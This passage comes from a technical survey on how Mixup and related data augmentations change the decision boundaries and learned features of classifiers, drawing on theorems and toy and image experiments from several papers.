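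When μ = (1, 1) and κ is large, the training examples lie close to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and all the Mixup blends lie close to the line through them. Changing w along (1, −1), perpendicular to that line, barely affects the ERM or Mixup loss, so finding the right value for that component of w takes many examples. Masking can take the first feature from one class and the second from the other, which produces points near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The loss at these points changes sharply when w changes along (1, −1).

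However, the labels of these new points contain no information about Σ. In Oh and Yun's version, where λ is the probability that each feature comes from the first example, the average label at both points is one half. The loss at these points is lowest when w gives both features equal weight, so as κ grows, the solution tends towards the direction (1, 1) whatever Σ is. The optimal direction in the example is (½, 2). ERM also tends towards (1, 1) when the sample is too small, but more data would correct this for ERM and not for masking.

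Mixup avoids this bias because its loss does not determine the direction of w in the limit. If all the examples lay exactly at μ and −μ, adding any vector perpendicular to μ to w would leave the Mixup loss unchanged. At any finite κ, the remaining noise determines which of these solutions has the lowest loss, and this moves w towards Σ⁻¹μ. With masking, the artificial points determine the direction even without this noise.

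In the experiment, masking produced a direction other than the optimal one at both κ = 0.5 and κ = 2, although the theorem guarantees a deviation only for large κ. CutMix works well on images in practice, and Oh and Yun do not conclude that it misplaces the boundary there. They note that the effect of such methods depends heavily on the data, and speculate that the distortion may be small for images or even helpful, for instance because useful features appear together more often. The smaller sample requirement would then be an advantage.

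*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) analyses a model closer to images, in which each input is a set of patches. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, and the others contain mostly noise. The two-layer network applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results, so a pasted feature contributes as much to the score as it did in its original image. Oh and Yun prove that CutMix learns all the features, including very rare ones, and reaches nearly perfect test accuracy, whereas ERM memorises noise in examples whose features are rare.

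## Curved boundaries on two-dimensional data

A linear classifier's boundary can only turn or shift, whereas a neural network's can also bend. Published accounts differ on how Mixup affects this bending. On one toy dataset, Chidambaram and colleagues found highly nonlinear boundaries with Mixup and an almost straight one with ERM. *Position* describes the opposite effect of Mixup on toy data, with boundaries that "straighten along line segments" between examples. Much of this difference comes from the data used and from two meanings of "linear", which can describe a straight boundary or a probability that changes at a constant rate.

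### Why ERM can stop at a straight line

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two versions of the two-moons data. In the first, no straight line separated the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary. In the second, they moved the crescents slightly so that a line could separate them by a margin of 0.1. The network then told the classes apart almost entirely by the horizontal coordinate. Its training loss was close to zero, but its boundary ran very near some of the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, the Adam optimiser, other architectures and other coordinate systems all failed to produce a curved boundary.

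As with linear classifiers, an example's weight in the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as its score grows. Once the horizontal coordinate alone gives an example a score of 5, the example provides about 1/75 as much gradient for learning from the vertical coordinate as it would in an untrained network. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They studied features that differ in frequency and found that the more frequent one slows the learning of the rarer one.

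Pezeshki and colleagues formalise the effect for very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately linear in their parameters θ. Write the outputs on the training set as Φθ, and let Y be the diagonal matrix of labels, +1 or −1. The singular value decomposition YΦ = USVᵀ splits the data into features with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and z = UᵀYΦθ gives the network's response to each feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2:

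dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

They derive this inequality for two features when the first is stronger and each appears weakly in the other's examples. Their loss includes weight decay, which is consistent with the experiment, where weight decay did not help.

Suppose class A lies on the curve y = sin x + 1.2 and class B on y = sin x − 1.2, over several periods. The curve y = sin x runs midway between them, but the line y = 0 also separates them, with a margin of 0.2. If a network computes the score f = 50y, every example's score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 10. The loss on each example is then below 0.00005, so almost no gradient remains to bend the line towards y = sin x.

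Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits. An example with a score of s in the right direction then has the loss

log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + (c/2)s²

where c sets the strength of the penalty. For c = 0.1 this loss is lowest at a score of about 1.6, and higher scores increase it. With a boundary at y = 0 and a score proportional to y, the scores within class A differ by a factor of 11 between the troughs and the crests of its curve, so most examples miss the best value. A score proportional to y − sin x is equal across the whole of class A, so it can reach the minimum for every example at once. On the two-moons data, spectral decoupling did produce a curved boundary with a larger margin.

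Mixup also penalises very high scores, as in the earlier two-point example, where the best score was about 3.5. In addition, it sets targets for points between the classes. At x = π/2, the sine data have a B example at height −0.2 and an A example at height 2.2. The line y = 0 crosses the segment between them where the share of A is 8%. Along the next 42% of the segment, the labels are mostly B but the classifier predicts A. ERM has no training points there, so these errors don't affect its loss. They do raise the Mixup loss, and the boundary would have to cross the segment at height 1 to remove them.

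Whether ERM produces a straight boundary when one would suffice depends on the optimiser and the data, so a straight boundary in one toy experiment is not a general property of ERM. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks on Gaussian data and found that gradient descent gave a linear boundary with a suboptimal margin, while Adam was less prone to this bias towards simple solutions. On two-moons data, however, switching to Adam did not help.

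A straight boundary is not always a fault. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can prevent a network from overfitting to weaker features if the training and test data share a dominant feature. The curved boundary is preferable if new inputs may fall closer to the line than the training data did, or if the dominant feature may stop being reliable.

### The margin theorem

Chidambaram and colleagues give a condition under which the Mixup-optimal classifier assigns a point x to class i. The point must lie on at least one segment between training examples, and it must meet two requirements:

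- On every segment through x that joins class i to another class, x is nearer to the class i end.
- No segment that joins two examples outside class i passes through x, whether or not those two examples share a class.

They prove that the classifier then predicts class i at x and is continuous there. The theorem covers any finite dataset in which all examples have equal weight. It has a further condition that only asymmetric mixing distributions can fail. Beta(α, α) is symmetric, so the theorem holds for every α.

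The result follows from averaging the mixed labels. If x meets both requirements, every mixed label at x gives class i more than half the weight, so their average does too.

A point that meets the condition can be as far from class i as half the distance from class i to the nearest other class. This can be much larger than the margin of the best straight line, which is half the distance between the convex hulls of the classes. In the sine example, the hulls are 0.4 apart, so the line's margin is 0.2. The nearest examples of opposite classes are about 1.74 apart, so the theorem allows a distance of up to 0.87.

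This distance is an upper limit, and a point within it can still fail the condition. In the earlier example with class A at 0 and class B at 1 and 3, the point 0.55 is 0.45 from the nearest B point, which is less than half the smallest distance between the classes. But on the segment from 0 to 3 it is nearer to A, so the condition fails for B. The Mixup-optimal classifier with α = 1 predicts A at 0.55, since its boundary is at 0.6.

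The requirement about segments outside class i matters just as much for curved data. In the sine example, a horizontal segment joins two neighbouring troughs of the upper curve, both at height 0.2. At x = π/2, the segment passes only 0.4 above a B example and is 1.8 from the nearest A example, but every blend on it is labelled A. Segments within a class therefore fill in the hollows of its shape, which works against a boundary that follows the data closely.

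### Why the boundary follows the data, and why it flattens

For the sine data, the point where the classes tie on a vertical segment between them lies exactly on the curve y = sin x. These points follow the shape of the gap, so no straight line can pass through all of them. Pairs of points that are close together also have extra influence because the segments joining them are short.

Pairs that are not vertically aligned have ties elsewhere. If the A example is at horizontal position u and the B example at v, their midpoint is at

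x = (u + v)/2

y = (sin u + sin v)/2 = sin((u + v)/2) · cos((u − v)/2)

The midpoints of all pairs with the same horizontal separation therefore lie on a sine curve of smaller amplitude. The amplitude is 0.88 for pairs 1 unit apart and 0.54 for pairs 2 units apart. It is zero for pairs half a wavelength apart, so their midpoints lie on the straight line y = 0.

Mixup averages the labels from all of these pairs, along with those from segments within each class. Its boundary should therefore follow the wave with a reduced amplitude. How much it flattens depends on the shape and extent of the data, since a longer stretch of wave contains more distant pairs. This explains how Mixup's boundary can be more curved than ERM's but flatter than the Bayes-optimal classifier's.

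### Tests on moons and waves

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their prediction on a version of the two-moons dataset from Pezeshki and colleagues, again with a two-layer network of 500 hidden units. They set the class separation to 0.5, trained on the full dataset at every step with Adam, and averaged the boundary over ten runs of 1,500 epochs. With ERM, the network again separated the classes essentially by the horizontal coordinate. With Mixup, the boundary curved strongly for both α = 1 and α = 1024.

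The curved boundary at α = 1024 is more surprising, because the mixing weight then has a standard deviation of only 0.011 and nearly every blend is close to a midpoint. Midpoints between the classes have labels close to one half, so they show where the classes tie but little about which class lies on which side. That information comes almost entirely from blends within each class. The curved boundary still agrees with the theorem, which does not depend on α.

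Their appendix adds plots for α = 32, 64, 128 and 512, and repeats the whole range at a separation of 0.1. At this smaller separation, even ERM captured more of the curvature, so the difference between the methods is clearest when the classes are easy to separate. Pezeshki and colleagues saw the same trend, with a curved ERM boundary when no line could separate the crescents. However, their ERM boundary was still straight at a margin of 0.1, so the two papers probably measure separation differently and their values should not be compared directly.

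Oh and Yun ran a similar experiment on two sine-shaped classes, using a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units, 500 training examples, α = 1 and 1,500 epochs of full-batch Adam. They kept the class means fixed and varied the size of the waves, which controlled how easily the classes could be separated. Their plots include the Bayes-optimal boundary, which the two-moons plots lack, so readers can judge whether a learned boundary is in the right place.

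With large waves, the ERM and Mixup boundaries both followed the optimal curve. With small waves, the ERM boundary became a straight line, while the Mixup boundary still followed the wave with slight distortion. Oh and Yun note that the distorted optimum resembles a sine curve of slightly smaller amplitude, as the midpoint formula predicts. Masking also gave a curved boundary, but with more distortion than Mixup.

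Oh and Yun attribute Mixup's success to blends of examples from opposite classes, which fall near the optimal boundary, where there are few real examples. They give the same intuition for their sample-size theorem, although the theorem does not cover a two-layer network. As in the linear case, finding the right boundary can improve accuracy only slightly here, because the waves are small and a straight line already separates the classes well.

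### When Mixup makes a boundary smoother

*Kernel-convoluted Deep Neural Networks with Data Augmentation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) also uses two-moons but describes Mixup as smoothing the boundary. In the standard version it uses, the crescents interlock and no straight line separates them. An ERM network must bend its boundary to fit the training set, and it can also add bends that fit only the noise in the sample. Removing these extra bends makes the boundary smoother.

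This result is compatible with that of Chidambaram and colleagues. ERM's boundary curved too little on the separated crescents, so Mixup added curvature. On the interlocking crescents, ERM's boundary already had to curve, so Mixup could reduce unnecessary variation. In both cases, the blended examples made the boundary depend more on the overall arrangement of the classes, which a few examples near the boundary represent poorly.

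Kim and colleagues compared Mixup with their own method, kernel convolution, which replaces a network's output at each point with an average over nearby points. It gave a visibly smoother boundary than Mixup. But smoother need not mean closer to the Bayes-optimal boundary. Take the function f = y − sin x, whose boundary is a sine curve, and average it with a Gaussian kernel of width h. The result is

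y − e^(−h²/2) sin x

With h = 0.5, the amplitude of the boundary falls to 0.88. Local averaging flattens both real and accidental curves, and a plot of the learned boundary alone does not show which kind the averaging has removed.

The method in *DReS* trains a network together with a spline-smoothed version of its own outputs. The paper's spiral experiment compared a three-layer network trained this way with one trained with Mixup. It judged smoothness largely by the spacing of contour lines, so it mainly concerns how gradually the output changes. The figure has no ERM panel and therefore can't show whether Mixup straightens or bends a boundary compared with ERM.

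Spirals also suit the margin theorem poorly. A segment between two distant points on one arm often crosses the other arm, so many points near that other arm fail the theorem's condition. A result on spirals may therefore not hold for two separated crescents.

### Two meanings of "linear"

The toy figure in the original Mixup paper by Zhang and colleagues, made with α = 1, shades the plane by the predicted probability of one class. The shading changes more gradually with Mixup than with ERM, but a boundary with a gradual transition can still be curved.

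The sine example shows how different these properties are. The function

p(A) = ½ + (y − sin x)/2.4

rises linearly from 0 to 1 along every vertical segment from class B to class A. Its boundary, where p(A) = ½, is the curve y = sin x. Conversely, a classifier with the score f = 50y has a perfectly straight boundary but a very abrupt change in probability across it.

If a function changed linearly between every pair of points in the plane, it would have the form w·x + b, and its boundary would be a straight line. Such a function can rarely fit Mixup's targets, which have one value at every example of class A and another at every example of class B. It can fit them only if each class lies on a line parallel to the boundary. For any other arrangement, a function has to bend somewhere to fit the targets.

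*Position* combines the two meanings by pairing its statement about straightening with its prediction of roughly linear logits. It cites the original Mixup paper for this idea and does not test the boundary's shape. The statement is best read as a claim about outputs along a segment, because as a description of the boundary's shape it conflicts with the experiments on separated moons and small waves.

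Kim and colleagues' account of Mixup is similarly ambiguous. They write that Mixup reduces oscillations between observed points by constraining the model to behave linearly there. Fewer oscillations along a segment can mean fewer boundary crossings, and so less fragmentation. But the boundary can still curve strongly when every segment between opposite classes crosses it only once, as the vertical segments in the sine example show.

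### What the plots leave open

All of these studies judged boundary shape by eye, and none of their toy figures includes a measure of curvature. The two-moons plots are harder to interpret because they show averages over ten runs. If individual boundaries bent in different directions, their average could look straighter than any of them. A strongly curved average is better evidence of curvature, since many runs must bend in similar places to produce it, but it does not show how much the runs varied.

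Mixup also works to better advantage in two dimensions because its blends constrain the boundary almost everywhere near the data, which they cannot do in the space of images. A set of 500 points has 124,750 pairs, and the segments between them densely cover much of the plane.

In the plane, some pairs of examples from opposite classes are much closer than others, and the short segments joining them follow the local shape of the gap between the classes. In high dimensions, distances between examples tend to be more similar, so the nearest pairs have less extra influence on the boundary. The flattening may also weaken, because it depends on segments that meet or nearly meet. The toy results do not show which of these changes matters more for images.

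A smoother boundary on two-dimensional data is also a poor guide to accuracy on images. Kim and colleagues' kernel convolution gave a smoother boundary than Mixup on two-moons, but it raised a ResNet-34's CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 95.01% to 95.06%, while Mixup raised it to 96.11%. The *DReS* contours on the spirals looked clearly smoother than Mixup's, but CIFAR-10 accuracy over five runs was 95.8% for *DReS* (standard deviation 0.1 points) and 95.6% for Mixup (0.2 points).

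## Which features the classifier learns to use

The earlier layers of a classification network turn an input x into a list of numbers h(x), and the last layer is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of those numbers. Two classes therefore have equal logits on a hyperplane in the space of h, and any bend in the input-space boundary comes from the earlier layers. If these layers do not respond to a pattern in the input, such as a cow's horns, then adding or removing the pattern does not change h(x) and cannot move the input across the boundary.

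Theorists study which features, or patterns in the data, a network responds to after training. On the separated two-moons data, gradient starvation caused the ERM classifier to use only the horizontal coordinate, while Mixup led it to use the vertical coordinate as well. Several proofs describe how Mixup changes the learned features on other kinds of data, and their results seem contradictory at first.

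### Two features for every class

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, study data in which each class has two features and either one is enough to identify it. In their simplest version, an example is

x = βv₁ + (1 − β)v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the features of its class and β is uniform between 0.1 and 0.9. All feature vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

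Suppose a linear model computes each class's logit by giving weight a to that class's first feature and b to its second. An example of class A then has logit aβ + b(1 − β) for A and 0 for B. With a = 100 and b = 0, the correct class's logit is at least 10 for every example, so the ERM loss can approach zero without the second feature.

Midpoint Mixup fixes the mixing weight λ at ½, which is the limit of ordinary Mixup as α goes to infinity. When it blends an A example of strength β with a B example of strength β′, the label demands a tie, but the gap between the two logits is

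½(a − b)(β − β′)

With a = 20, b = 0, β = 0.9 and β′ = 0.1, the gap is 8 and the loss is 4.0, compared with 0.69 when the gap is zero. The gap is zero for every pair only when a = b. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, with very high probability over the training sample, a linear model approaches the lowest possible Midpoint Mixup loss only if it responds equally to both features of every class.

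This exact result holds only for midpoints. With equal weights, the gap at mixing weight λ is a(2λ − 1), which is linear in λ, but matching the labels requires a gap of log(λ/(1 − λ)). These gaps are equal at λ = ½ but not in general. Chidambaram and colleagues expect other reasonable mixing distributions to favour nearly equal weights too, but do not prove it.

On this data, a linear model trained by gradient descent with ERM learns both features anyway, so the main theorems use harder data and a two-layer network. With k classes, each input has about k² patches. A few patches contain the features of the true class, in pairs whose strengths add up to a constant, so one is weak where the other is strong. The other patches contain faint traces of other classes' features, with strengths of about k^(−1.5). For 100 classes, 10,000 traces of 0.001 add up to 10, while the true features have strengths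 of order 1, so a linear classifier can fail. The network avoids this by using a smoothed ReLU, which is linear for larger inputs but proportional to the eighth power of small ones, so it suppresses the traces.

The same activation function makes ERM learn only one feature. While responses are small, each feature's gradient is proportional to the seventh power of the network's response to it. If the random initial weights respond 10% more strongly to feature 1 than to feature 2, the response to feature 1 grows about twice as fast, and the gap widens. Once feature 1 is enough to classify the training examples confidently, the gradients shrink and the response to feature 2 stops growing. Under Midpoint Mixup, unequal responses keep producing errors on the blended examples, so the weaker feature continues to receive a gradient until its response catches up.

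Chidambaram and colleagues count a feature as learned if the network still classifies an example correctly after they replace the class's other feature with zeros. For large enough k and large enough training sets, they prove that ERM reaches perfect training accuracy but learns exactly one feature for nearly all classes, while Midpoint Mixup learns both for every class. They note that one feature is enough for perfect test accuracy on this distribution. The two boundaries therefore agree on ordinary inputs and differ on inputs that lack the feature ERM has learned.

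To test this on images, they gave each training image extra colour channels containing an image from another class, always the same one for a given class. They scaled the true image by a random γ between 0 and 1 and the added one by 1 − γ. At test time the extra channels were blank, so a network that relied on them would fail. A ResNet-18 made these errors, averaged over five runs:

| Training method | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
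|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.6% | 27.8% | 69.3% |
| Midpoint Mixup | 14.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 9.7% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

Both kinds of Mixup did better than ERM, although the gap between Midpoint Mixup and ERM on Fashion-MNIST is about as large as the variation between runs. Ordinary Mixup did best on all three datasets, so the gain cannot come only from the exact balance that midpoints enforce. All of these networks trained with the extra channels, and Mixup often improves accuracy without them, so the error rates do not show how much of the gain comes from feature learning.

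### Common features, rare features and noise

A classifier can also fit noise instead of learning a feature. Zou and colleagues study two classes, each with a common feature that appears in most of its examples and a rare one that appears in the rest. Each input again consists of patches. One contains the feature, a few contain faint copies of the common features of either class, and the others contain random noise. The share of examples with a rare feature, ρ, is about n^(−3/4) for n training examples. Ignoring constants, that is about ten examples in a training set of 10,000.

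With ERM, a two-layer network with a quadratic activation first learns the common features. The loss on the rare examples remains high, and the network can lower it either by learning the rare feature or by memorising the noise in each example. It learns the rare feature at a rate proportional to ρ, the fraction of examples that are rare, and memorises the noise at a rate proportional to n^(−1/2). With n = 10,000, ρ is 0.001 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01, so the network memorises the noise faster, and every training example ends up on the correct side of the boundary. The memorised noise doesn't help classify a new rare example, so the prediction depends on a faint copy of a common feature, which is as likely to belong to the wrong class as to the right one. Zou and colleagues prove that the test error is at least ρ/2.01, which is about half the rare examples but only 0.05% of all inputs in this illustration.

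Mixup links the two features. Some blends of a common and a rare example from the same class contain a patch λv + (1 − λ)v′, where v is the common feature and v′ the rare one. For a neuron with weights w and a quadratic activation, this patch pushes w towards v′ in proportion to

(1 − λ)[λ w·v + (1 − λ) w·v′]

With λ = 0.7, w·v = 1 and w·v′ = 0.001, the push is 0.21. An unmixed rare example would give a push of only 0.001, because its gradient depends on w·v′ alone. Growth in the common feature therefore makes the rare one grow too.

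Blends across classes could make the neurons of class 2 respond to the rare feature of class 1, but early in training this effect nearly cancels. The network still predicts about ½ for each class, and every pair occurs in both orders. In one order the label for class 2 is above the prediction by λ − ½, and in the other it is below by the same amount. The effect of same-class blends doesn't cancel, because the label gives the class its full weight in both orders. The cancellation becomes less exact as the predictions move away from ½, so the proof covers only this early phase of training.

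By the end of that phase, the response to the rare feature is only about ρ times the response to the common one, but this is enough to outweigh the faint copies, whose strength is 1/n. Zou and colleagues prove that, for a fixed λ between ½ and 1, the test error is close to zero at some point during training. In input space, the Mixup boundary puts new rare examples on the correct side, whereas the ERM boundary fits the noise in the rare training examples.

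Their account attributes Mixup's benefit mainly to blends of same-class examples. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, mixing only within classes did no better than ERM, so rare features may explain only part of Mixup's benefit on photographs.

The theory also predicts that a network keeps a rare feature after Mixup stops, because later ERM gradients reinforce it. Zou and colleagues tested this on 300 synthetic examples, a tenth of them rare. Networks trained with ERM learned the rare feature much less well than those trained with Mixup. Switching Mixup off halfway through training preserved the rare feature and strengthened the common one. On CIFAR-10, all four architectures they tried with standard augmentation were more accurate when Mixup was switched off three quarters of the way through training than when it was used throughout. Yu, Wang and Wu (2021), in *Mixup Without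 Hesitation*, had already obtained strong results in less training time by gradually replacing Mixup with basic augmentation. These image results support the idea that Mixup helps early in training, but they do not show that it helps by teaching the network rare features.

Cutout, an augmentation that blanks out part of an input, has a similar effect to Mixup. In the patch model that Oh and Yun use to analyse CutMix, a classifier trained with Cutout learns rare features that ERM misses, but not the rarest ones.

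### A preference for features that vary little

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, show that Mixup can also make a classifier ignore a useful feature. Suppose the first of two features is 0.1 for every example of class 1 and −0.1 for every example of class 0. The second is 1 or 3 for class 1 and −1 or −3 for class 0, with equal probability. The second feature separates the classes far more widely, and ERM converges to the maximum-margin direction, (0.1, 1). With α = 1 and balanced classes, the Mixup loss has its minimum at about (35, 0), which gives the second feature no weight. The two boundaries are 84 degrees apart, and the margin is 0.1 with Mixup and about 1 with ERM.

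The weight of 35 gives every example of class 1 a score of 3.5, the best value in the earlier two-point example. Any weight on the second feature would make some scores too high and others too low.

Chidambaram and Ge prove that when a linear classifier is trained with Mixup, its weight on the high-variance features approaches zero as the variance of the low-variance features approaches zero. The result holds for every symmetric mixing distribution that produces some blended inputs. It also holds for label smoothing, which gives the classifier's score a finite optimum without mixing inputs. Under ERM with weight decay, by contrast, the high-variance features account for at least half of the weight vector's squared length if they separate the classes better than the low-variance features do. The same is true of the maximum-margin solution.

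Mixup's preference for the less variable feature helps when that feature is reliable on new data. In Oh and Yun's Gaussian model, the Bayes-optimal boundary also gives more weight to the less noisy feature, so favouring it is correct. But if photographs of cows always have the same green background, the background varies less than the cows, and a boundary based on it fails when a cow stands on a beach.

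Chidambaram and Ge ran two tests in which a feature matched the class in training but not in testing. In the first, they trained logistic regression to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 after replacing one pixel value in each training image with a small number whose sign gave the class. The test images kept their original pixels. Mixup and label smoothing had high test error at every setting they tried, including values of α up to 8, because the classifier relied on the altered pixel. Weight decay gave much lower error at every positive value they tried. In the second test, they gave handwritten digits faint background colours that matched their classes only in training, and a two-layer network showed the same pattern.

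The comparison is between Mixup without weight decay and ERM with weight decay, but practitioners often use Mixup and weight decay together. In the two-feature example, a weight decay coefficient of 0.001 would add 0.61 to the loss at (35, 0), more than double the minimum Mixup loss of about 0.27. Even a vector of zeros would then have a lower total loss than (35, 0), so the combined method would have to use the second feature. The theorem therefore describes a tendency of the Mixup loss that other parts of training can offset.

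For nonlinear models, Chidambaram and Ge prove only that, for blends with given classes and a given λ, the Mixup loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times the variance of the predicted probabilities. A network can use a variable feature and still keep this variance low by mapping the feature's different values to nearly the same output, so the bound does not determine which features the network uses.

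### Whether diversity and low variance conflict

The preference for low variance can lead a classifier to learn more than one feature. In the data for Midpoint Mixup, the strengths of the two features, β and 1 − β, always add up to 1. The score varies if the classifier uses only one feature but is constant if it weights both equally, so their combination is the minimum-variance feature, as Chidambaram and Ge point out. They also note that the common and rare features of Zou and colleagues are fixed within each class and only the surrounding noise varies. Learning both features is then a way to give common and rare examples similar scores without relying on noise.

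Mixup should combine features of similar variance even when their strengths do not compensate for each other. Suppose two features have independent strengths with a mean of 1. For a given average score, the score's variance is lowest when each feature's weight is inversely proportional to that feature's variance. Equal variances give equal weights, but variances of 0.01 and 1 give weights in the ratio 100 to 1. Mixup should therefore give little weight to a feature that varies much more than the others.

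This also explains why Mixup resisted a misleading cue in one image experiment and relied on one in the other. In the first, the added channels varied in strength from image to image and were strong when the true image was weak, so the classifier needed both to produce a steady output. In the second, the altered pixel had a fixed value for each class, so the classifier could produce a steady output from that pixel alone.

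Chidambaram and Ge's proof describes the exact minimum for linear models, so it does not depend on the path of training. The two proofs about diversity instead analyse gradient descent in two-layer networks and compare Mixup with ERM without weight decay. Neither covers a λ that varies from blend to blend, as in ordinary Mixup.

A harder disagreement comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*. They also give each class two features, but some examples contain only one. They prove that augmentations which remove features, such as cropping, make a network learn both. Mixing features does not. The network still learns one feature per class and misclassifies about half of the single-feature test examples, as with ERM. What mixing changes is the strength of the response, which grows by a factor of at least

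0.6 / (0.6 − C₂ − C₃)

where C₂ is the amount by which mixing weakens an example's own features and C₃ the amount by which it strengthens those of other classes. With both at 0.2, the response is three times as strong. The stronger response improves accuracy only on noisier inputs.

The proof requires C₂ + C₃ to be less than 0.6, so that an example's own features remain stronger than the added ones. This rules out the even blends that force balance in Midpoint Mixup. Li and colleagues use the version of the Mixup loss with unmixed labels, in which λ follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution. When α = 1, λ is below ½ in a quarter of draws, and the example that supplies the label is then the weaker of the two. Their theorem is better suited to small values of α, because most blends are then close to a real example.

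On CIFAR-100, Mixup raised the test accuracy of a VGG-16 from 63.7% to 67.4% and of a DenseNet-121 from 73.8% to 75.6%. According to the theorem, Mixup should give no gain on test data from the training distribution, so either the test images count as noisier than the training images or Mixup has an effect that the model omits. Random cropping alone reached 69.3% and 77.8%, and adding Mixup raised these to 71.4% and 79.6%. The further gain is consistent with the two methods having different effects, but the features a network has learned can't be determined from accuracy alone.

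### Where blends land in the last layer

Mixup's effect can also be seen in the space of h, where the decision boundary is flat. Late in ERM training, the h(x) of all training examples in a class tend to gather at one point. The points for different classes lie at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to one another, so three classes form an equilateral triangle. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse.

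In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) looked for the corresponding pattern under Mixup. They trained a wide residual network and a vision transformer on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with α = 1, and projected the last-layer outputs for blends of images from three classes onto a plane. Blends of images from the same class gathered at that class's corner, whatever the value of λ. Blends of images from different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, with the most even blends near the middle. In networks trained with ERM, the region between the corners was disordered.

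Blends crowd together near the boundary because the logit gap that matches a blend's label is not linear in λ. Suppose the logit gap between A and B is 10 at the corner for A and −10 at the corner for B. If h changed at a constant rate from one corner to the other, a blend with λ = 0.9 would have a gap of 8, but the gap that matches its label is log 9, or about 2.2. All blends with λ between 0.1 and 0.9, which are 80% of the draws for α = 1, should therefore lie in the middle 22% of the distance between the corners. When Fisher and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error, which is lowest when the outputs themselves are linear in λ, the blends lay on straight lines between the corners.

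They also derive the best positions mathematically. The derivation treats h for each kind of blend as a free variable and assumes that the last layer's weight vectors have the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse. Same-class blends then have one best position for all λ, while the best position of a cross-class blend is a combination of the two classes' weight vectors that depends on λ. For three classes, the predicted channels form a hexagon. Some trained networks had more elongated channels, probably because such distortions barely raise the loss. Fixing the last layer in the symmetric arrangement brought the channels closer to the prediction.

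These channels show how the network orders blended training images around a flat boundary. They do not locate the boundary in input space, since very different functions h could produce the same picture. *SAMix* (2025), which presents a method for learning tasks in sequence, treats the channels as evidence of "smoother separation", but the smoothness concerns the spacing of the blends, not the curvature of the input-space boundary. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the geometry improves calibration because the network is less confident about inputs near the middle of a channel, and these inputs are also more likely to fall on the wrong side. That explanation assumes that test images behave like slightly displaced training blends. The pattern also does not guarantee better accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the wide residual network scored 94.2% with Mixup and 95.1% without it.

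## Measurements on image classifiers

The boundary between two classes is flat in the last layer, but it can have any shape in the space of the images themselves, where nobody can draw all of it. For the two-dimensional two-moons dataset, a program can evaluate the network at the 10,000 points of a 100 by 100 grid and colour each point by its predicted class. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) point out in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* that the same resolution in n dimensions takes 100ⁿ evaluations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a grid with only two settings for each value would contain about 10⁹²⁵ images.

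Researchers measure parts of the decision boundary by searching for the boundary point nearest to an image, counting the class regions on a line or plane through a few images, or computing the curvature at sampled boundary points. Two boundaries can match on one of these measurements and differ on another. For example, a plane and a sphere can be the same distance from an image but have different curvature.

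### Distance to the boundary

Researchers usually estimate an image's margin with an adversarial attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel, alters the image slightly to raise the loss, and moves it back within a set distance of the original if it has gone too far. Once the predicted class changes, the decision boundary lies between the original image and the altered one, so the distance between them is an upper bound on the margin. A better search might find a smaller change that also switches the class.

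Oh and Yun trained a VGG19 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ERM, Mixup and CutMix, using 300 epochs for each method and α = 1 for both mixing methods. They then used PGD to compare how far each network's decision boundary was from the data. For both architectures, the boundary was farthest with Mixup and nearest with ERM, with CutMix in between. Oh and Yun consider this consistent with their linear theory, in which Mixup needs fewer examples to find the best boundary and masking, as in CutMix, distorts it. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because nobody knows the Bayes-optimal boundary for photographs and so can't tell whether Mixup moved the boundary closer to it.

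Distance also gives information that boundary thickness does not. Yang and colleagues found thicker boundaries with Mixup on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as well as on CIFAR-10. But a thicker boundary need not be farther away. Let g(x) be the gap between the logits of the predicted class and a rival class. To first order, the distance from x to the boundary between them is

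distance ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

Temperature scaling multiplies the gap and the gradient by the same factor, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. Mixup also lowers both, so the boundary moves away only if the gradient falls by a larger factor than the gap. Oh and Yun's result suggests that the gradient does fall by a larger factor.

The quality of the search can bias such a comparison. Burfitt and colleagues noticed that, in networks trained long past their best test loss, the gradient away from the boundary was often so small that the computer rounded it to zero. An attack that follows gradients then fails, and the boundary seems farther away than it is. If this happened more often with ERM, the experiment would understate Mixup's advantage. If the Mixup loss curved more sharply around the images, the attack could instead miss nearby parts of the Mixup network's boundary, and the experiment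 would overstate the advantage.

Oh and Yun used a weight decay of 0.0001 for all three methods. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, that value suited Mixup, but ERM did better with 0.0005. An ERM network trained with its own best weight decay might have had a different margin.

### Regions on lines and planes

Li and colleagues estimate the region count by evaluating a network at 200 points on each of 100 segments between random training images. Regions that are separate on a segment may still be connected through the rest of the input space, so the count describes only the segments and not the whole boundary.

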